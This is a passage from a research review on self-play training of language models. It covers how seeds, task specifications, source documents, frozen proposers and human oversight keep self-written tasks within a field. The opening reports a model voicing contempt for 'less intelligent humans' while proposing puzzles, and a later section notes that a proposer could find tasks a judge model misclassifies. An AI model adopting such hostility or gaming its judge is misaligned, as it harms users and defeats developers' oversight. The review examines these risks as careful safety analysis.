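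The wording suggests that the model was proposing a task at the time. If so, it had been prompted to write a hard puzzle for what the prompt called an I.Q. test. Outsmarting an intelligent machine is a fair description of that job, since the reward is higher for tasks that the solver usually fails. People who set competition puzzles might boast similarly. A base model was also trained on a lot of fiction about machines and humans, and can easily continue a prompt about intelligence tests in that style.

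That reading makes the passage less alarming, but the prompt explains the talk of difficulty better than it explains the contempt for "less intelligent humans". A hostile tone could also persist through training, since it doesn't lower the model's reward. If the model later worked with people or tools, developers would want to know whether the tone affected the model's actions.

The passage is weak evidence about self-play, like a single case report in medicine. To find out whether training caused it, researchers could give the starting model and the trained model the same proposer prompts, with and without the mention of an I.Q. test, and count the hostile passages in each set of outputs. They could also run ordinary safety tests on the trained Llama model, since the Absolute Zero models that Shao and colleagues tested all came from the Qwen family.

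## Experiments on keeping self-proposed tasks within bounds

Protecting a model's refusals doesn't change its training tasks, but developers can also try to steer the tasks themselves. They can give the proposer examples, specifications or documents, stop it from learning, or choose some of the tasks by hand. These methods influence what a task is about, whereas Absolute Zero's package bans and determinism checks mostly limit what a program may do. The researchers who tried these methods mainly wanted more varied or more useful tasks, so their experiments are better evidence of a restriction's drawbacks than of whether it keeps tasks in one field.

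### Seeds that anchor and widen

Developers give the proposer examples, called seeds, to guide what it writes. For a coding specialist, they might put ten list-sorting programs in the prompt and ask for an eleventh.

In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) tested how much seeds change what a model writes. Their reference set was 175 instructions from the seed pool of Self-Instruct, an earlier method for expanding a small set of instructions into a large training set. They generated 1,000 queries (requests a solver could practise on) under each condition and compared them by meaning.

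They measured variety with the Vendi score, the effective number of distinct kinds of query in a set. In the simplest case, queries of the same kind mean exactly the same thing and different kinds have nothing in common. If pᵢ is the share of queries of kind i, the score is then:

V = exp( −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ )

Two equally common kinds of query give a score of 2. If one kind makes up 90% of the queries and the other 10%, the score is about 1.4. Real queries are similar to varying degrees, so the full calculation uses the similarity of every pair, but the score has the same meaning.

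Without seeds, the models wrote noticeably different mixes of queries, which Yu and colleagues attribute to habits from pretraining. DeepSeek-V4 scored highest at 12.0, meaning that its 1,000 queries amounted to only about a dozen kinds. GPT-5.5 scored 11.1, and Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2 scored lower. If a developer provides no seeds, much of the curriculum depends on the starting model.

Yu and colleagues used the seeds in four ways: expanding on a few examples in the prompt, rewriting a single seed, naming a topic, and drawing on the whole dataset. All four moved the queries closer to the seed pool, which had a variety score of 20.0. The first two methods stayed near that score, while drawing on the whole dataset raised it to 29.1. Naming a topic gave an intermediate pattern.

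Seeds can therefore both anchor a proposer's questions and make them more varied. A model that mostly repeats a dozen kinds of question without seeds may write nearly thirty kinds with them, many similar to seeds in the pool.

A score above 20.0 doesn't prove that the queries went beyond the pool. If nine in ten seeds were about sorting and the rest about searching, the pool would score 1.4, and a proposer that wrote equal numbers of each would score 2 without adding a new kind. A set of 1,000 queries can also include more rare kinds than a set of 175. Li and colleagues found with R-Zero that questions can look varied but require the same skills.

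The Self-Instruct pool is also a poor model of a specialist's field, because it covers many kinds of request. Researchers could repeat the experiment with seeds from a single field and count how many of the 1,000 queries fall outside it.

No model was trained on the tasks written in this experiment. Yu and colleagues warn that a training loop could amplify the biases of a seed set, because the proposer would extend patterns in the seeds and early rewards would reinforce some of them. The range of tasks would then shrink, possibly without an immediate fall in test scores. For future systems, they propose monitoring the mix of tasks, drawing on the whole dataset when the range shrinks, and naming topics to keep the tasks relevant to a domain, but they have not tested these measures.

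*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) introduces R-Few, which adds human-written examples to R-Zero's training loop. The proposer's prompt contains k examples from a small, high-quality pool, and the solver practises on both human-written and self-written questions. With k at zero, the method reduces to R-Zero. The examples are meant to prevent "semantic drift" by keeping new questions close to real ones, but they only influence the proposer and do not rule out any subject. Running the system with several values of k and sorting the questions by subject would show how closely the proposer keeps to the subjects of the examples.

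### A specification for every task

*Tool-R0* (Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gives the proposer a short specification instead of examples. It trains small language models to call tools, such as a function that books a flight. The proposer writes a user's request, a menu of tools and the correct call or calls. The solver receives the request and the menu, and must produce the calls.

Each specification has four parts:

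s = (d, c, m, n)

Here d is the domain, c is the context (a single message or a conversation), m is the number of tools on the menu and n is the number of correct calls. A program draws a new specification for every task. It picks the domain uniformly at random from a list of 32 that includes finance, healthcare and travel.

Users can change both the list and the probabilities. A developer who wanted a travel assistant could set the probability of travel to 1 and the others to 0. Acikgoz and colleagues wanted a general-purpose agent, so they trained on the full list.

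The specification determines what the prompt asks for, but the reward does not enforce the domain. The proposer earns reward if a program can read its output, if the correct call uses a tool on the menu with all required inputs, and if the values in the call appear in the request. It earns more for suitable difficulty and for a call that fits the request. A clear request for a flight can still earn the full reward when the specification calls for insurance.

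Two of the published tasks suggest that the proposer may not follow its specifications closely. The settings specify at least two tools on the menu for a task with one correct call, and three to five for a task with two. An early example has one tool for one call, and a later example has two tools for two calls. The number of tools matters less than the subject, and the published examples may be simplified, but the reward has no term that would correct either mismatch.

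Training raised a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's average on five tests of tool use from 24.85 to 47.84. Removing the reward for difficulty lowered the final score to 43.54, and replacing that reward's gradual edges with sharp cut-offs lowered it to 44.10. Acikgoz and colleagues report that proposers without specifications write repetitive tasks, but they kept the specifications in all of their published ablations (versions with one part removed or changed), so the effect of specifications on the score is unknown.

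The researchers also found that the self-written tasks resembled the five tests more closely and more evenly than existing training sets did. That resemblance is a measure of usefulness for a general agent, but in a specialist, such even coverage could be a sign that the curriculum was too broad.

A developer could add the missing check by having another model reject tasks that don't match their specifications. The judge would need clear instructions. Yu and colleagues tested nine models on 150 cases in which an answer's length, formatting or tone could mislead a judge. The models' average accuracy ranged from 0.36 to 0.54 without a marking scheme and from 0.64 to 0.84 with one. Recognising the subject of a request is probably easier than ignoring an impressive style. But a proposer writes thousands of tasks during training, so it has many chances to find ones the judge misclassifies.

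### Tasks drawn from documents

In *SPICE*, a system from Meta, one model both proposes and solves tasks. As proposer, it reads a passage of text and writes a question whose answer it takes from the passage, which it can't see when it later acts as solver. Liu, Jin and colleagues (2025) drew the passages from 20,000 documents, half of them mathematical and half from a broad collection for general reasoning. Taking answers from documents should reduce the risk that the model trains on its own mistakes, which can happen in R-Zero.

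If p is the share of the solver's eight attempts that succeed, the proposer's reward for a valid question is:

r = exp( −( p(1 − p) − 0.25 )² / 0.02 )

The reward is 1 when half of the attempts succeed, about 0.82 when two succeed and about 0.37 when one succeeds. As in Absolute Zero, the reward has no term for the question's subject. A question counts as valid if it has the right format, so the passage influences the subject only through the prompt.

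In one published example, the proposer wrote questions from a passage about the sizes of the Sun and Moon. After 50 training steps, it asked for the Moon's diameter, which the passage gives. After 480 steps, it asked how far away an alien planet's star would be if the planet's moon produced perfect eclipses. The later question was harder but still about astronomy. The researchers chose this example to illustrate growing difficulty, so it is weak evidence about how often questions stay close to their documents.

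The documents improved performance. A four-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model averaged 35.8 on eleven tests of mathematics and general reasoning before training. In the ablation, its average rose to 43.9 with documents and 40.7 without them.

Liu and colleagues also trained the model on each half of the collection separately. This comes closer to testing specialisation because it shows where the model improved. The starting model's averages in the table come from its scores in the main results.

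| Documents used in training | Mathematics | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 40.3 | 27.9 |
| Mathematics | 53.4 | 29.8 |
| General | 44.4 | 37.0 |
| Both | 50.6 | 35.0 |

The mathematical documents raised the mathematics score by about 13 points and the general score by only 2. The general documents raised the general score by about 9 points and the mathematics score by 4. Restricting the documents therefore kept much of the improvement in the chosen field, though some still spread to the other.

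Liu and colleagues conclude that the mixed collection is best overall, with an average of 44.9 compared with 43.2 for mathematics alone. However, the eleven individual scores they publish for the mathematics version average 45.0. On those scores, restricting the documents did not lower the average and only shifted the improvement towards mathematics, which is what a developer of a mathematical specialist would want. The comparison covers one model, and it measures the model's abilities rather than the content of the tasks it generated. Web pages about mathematics may also discuss physics or finance, so some questions could have been about other subjects without much effect on the scores.

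In another ablation, Liu and colleagues report that replacing their reward with Absolute Zero's lowered the average score from 44.9 to 40.7. But all eleven scores for that version are identical to those from their run of Absolute Zero itself, which practised on code without documents. The comparison probably doesn't isolate the effect of the reward.

### A proposer that stops learning

Developers can also freeze the proposer by keeping its weights fixed while the solver trains. If its prompts also stay the same, the mix of tasks it writes will not change, so developers can inspect a sample before training begins. If none of 1,000 randomly chosen tasks falls outside the field, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of all the proposer's tasks do.

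The mix of tasks that the solver practises on could still change in two ways. If the prompts include the proposer's past tasks, as in Absolute Zero, off-topic tasks can lead to more off-topic tasks even when the proposer's weights are fixed. Selecting tasks by difficulty can also increase the share of off-topic tasks. Suppose a frozen proposer writes 10,000 tasks, 100 of them off topic, and the developer keeps the 2,000 that the solver still finds difficult. If the solver has mastered most of the field but none of the off-topic tasks, all 100 may be kept, which would raise their share from 1% to 5%.

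In one of Absolute Zero's ablations, Zhao and colleagues trained the model only as a solver, and it averaged 45.4 instead of 46.8. This suggests that rewarding the proposer adds fairly little, perhaps because, as the researchers suggest, practice in one role interferes with the other. The solver-only model still wrote the new tasks itself, so the proposer's weights changed whenever the solver learned. The ablation therefore doesn't show how well a frozen proposer would work.

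In another version, Zhao and colleagues replaced the past examples in the deduction and abduction prompts with a fixed prompt. The overall average fell to 43.8, and the mathematics average fell from 38.4 to 33.1. They think the examples may help the proposer cover a wider range of problems. Taking out the examples removes one way tasks could drift, but in this test it lowered scores more than removing the proposer's reward did.

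Tool-R0 and SPICE include experiments with proposers whose weights were actually fixed. The scores in this table are comparable only within a row, because the systems were evaluated on different tests.

| System and solver | Proposer in the restricted version | Before training | Restricted version | Full version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero, 7 billion parameters | Unrewarded, but changes with the solver | 39.8 | 45.4 | 46.8 |
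| Tool-R0, 1.5 billion parameters | Frozen copy of the starting model | 24.85 | 41.65 | 47.84 |
| SPICE, 4 billion parameters | Separate, larger model with fixed weights | 35.8 | 43.0 | 44.9 |
| SPICE, 8 billion parameters | Separate, larger model with fixed weights | 43.0 | 45.6 | 48.7 |

With a fixed proposer, Tool-R0 kept about 73% of its improvement. In the SPICE test, the two main models kept about 79% and 46%, and two models from another family, OctoThinker, kept 60% and 65%. The SPICE figures may understate how much freezing the proposer reduces improvement, since the fixed proposer had 32 billion parameters and might have written better questions than the smaller models could. When Liu and colleagues instead left SPICE's own proposer untrained, the solver also improved more slowly.

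A further SPICE experiment helps explain the drawback of freezing the proposer. Liu and colleagues gave questions from later proposers to the solver from step 200 of training, and its success rate fell from 55% to 35%. When they gave the step-200 proposer's questions to later solvers, the success rate rose from 55% to 85%, so the old proposer's questions were becoming too easy. Bailey and colleagues saw the same problem with a frozen proposer in formal proof.

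A proposer can also be separate from the solver and keep learning, as in the full version of Tool-R0. When Acikgoz and colleagues made the two roles share weights, the average score dropped from 47.84 to 30.42. They attribute the drop to conflicting updates, because the proposer has to explore a wide range of requests while the solver has to make exact calls. Absolute Zero and SPICE both improve with shared weights, so the conflict may be specific to this kind of task or to small models.

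Separating the proposer from the solver also gives developers more control. Training the proposer no longer changes the model that people will use, and developers can restore an earlier proposer without undoing the solver's training. Separation does not prevent the proposer from changing subject as it learns, and none of these experiments included a count of tasks by subject.

### People in the training loop

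In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025), Weston (who also worked on SPICE) and Foerster argue against taking people out of the process. They propose co-improvement, in which AI systems and human researchers work together to identify problems, build tests, create training data and study failures. In self-improvement, by contrast, a system improves without human involvement.

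They expect this to be faster because people and current AI systems are good at different things. For past advances, such as the ImageNet collection of labelled images and the AlexNet neural network, researchers had to find the right data and method through many failed attempts. AI systems trained to collaborate could shorten that search. They also expect it to be safer because people who take part at every stage can see what is happening and steer it, whereas an autonomous system may pursue a badly specified goal.

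For a coding specialist, people could agree with the model on what it should learn, examine its mistakes after each round and then adjust the seeds, specifications or documents, without having to write or read every puzzle. With Tool-R0, for instance, a person who sets 32 domain weights influences thousands of tasks. The proposer would still choose the individual tasks, and people would have to notice when the mix no longer matched their intentions.

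Weston and Foerster support their case with argument and historical examples, not an experiment, so the effect on performance is unknown. They also do not aim to keep systems narrow. They expect successful co-improvement to end in a superintelligent system that can improve itself and that people have guided at each step.

The main objection, which Zhao and colleagues raise in defence of Absolute Zero, is that good human-written tasks are scarce and may eventually hold back a more capable system. Acikgoz and colleagues add that a fixed dataset cannot adapt to a model's weaknesses as they change. They trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model on four existing datasets of 4,000 to 210,000 examples. Its average scores ranged from 43.60 to 46.06, below Tool-R0's 47.84.

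That lead is modest. The five test scores published for Tool-R0 actually average 47.3, only 1.2 points above the best existing dataset, and the researchers have not yet published a full analysis of variation between runs. They also describe the existing datasets as "human- or model-generated", so the comparison may not be purely with tasks that people wrote. The results show that a small model can do without such datasets, but they are weak evidence that human choice limits progress.

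David Silver and Richard Sutton, whose work Weston and Foerster discuss, take the opposing view that AI is entering an "era of experience" in which systems learn mainly by acting for themselves. They accept that this gives people fewer chances to intervene and requires a lot of trust. Both sides agree that autonomy reduces human control, but they disagree about whether human involvement would slow progress enough to justify losing that control.

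Developers may be able to combine self-generated tasks with tasks from existing datasets. Acikgoz and colleagues took the model after each round of Tool-R0 and trained it further on ToolACE, one of the four existing datasets. After the third round, the combination did better than either kind of training alone. A developer could train a specialist first on tasks it generates itself, then on a smaller, carefully chosen set. The experiment measured general skill with tools, so it remains to be tested whether the final stage would also reverse any drift in a specialist's abilities or conduct.
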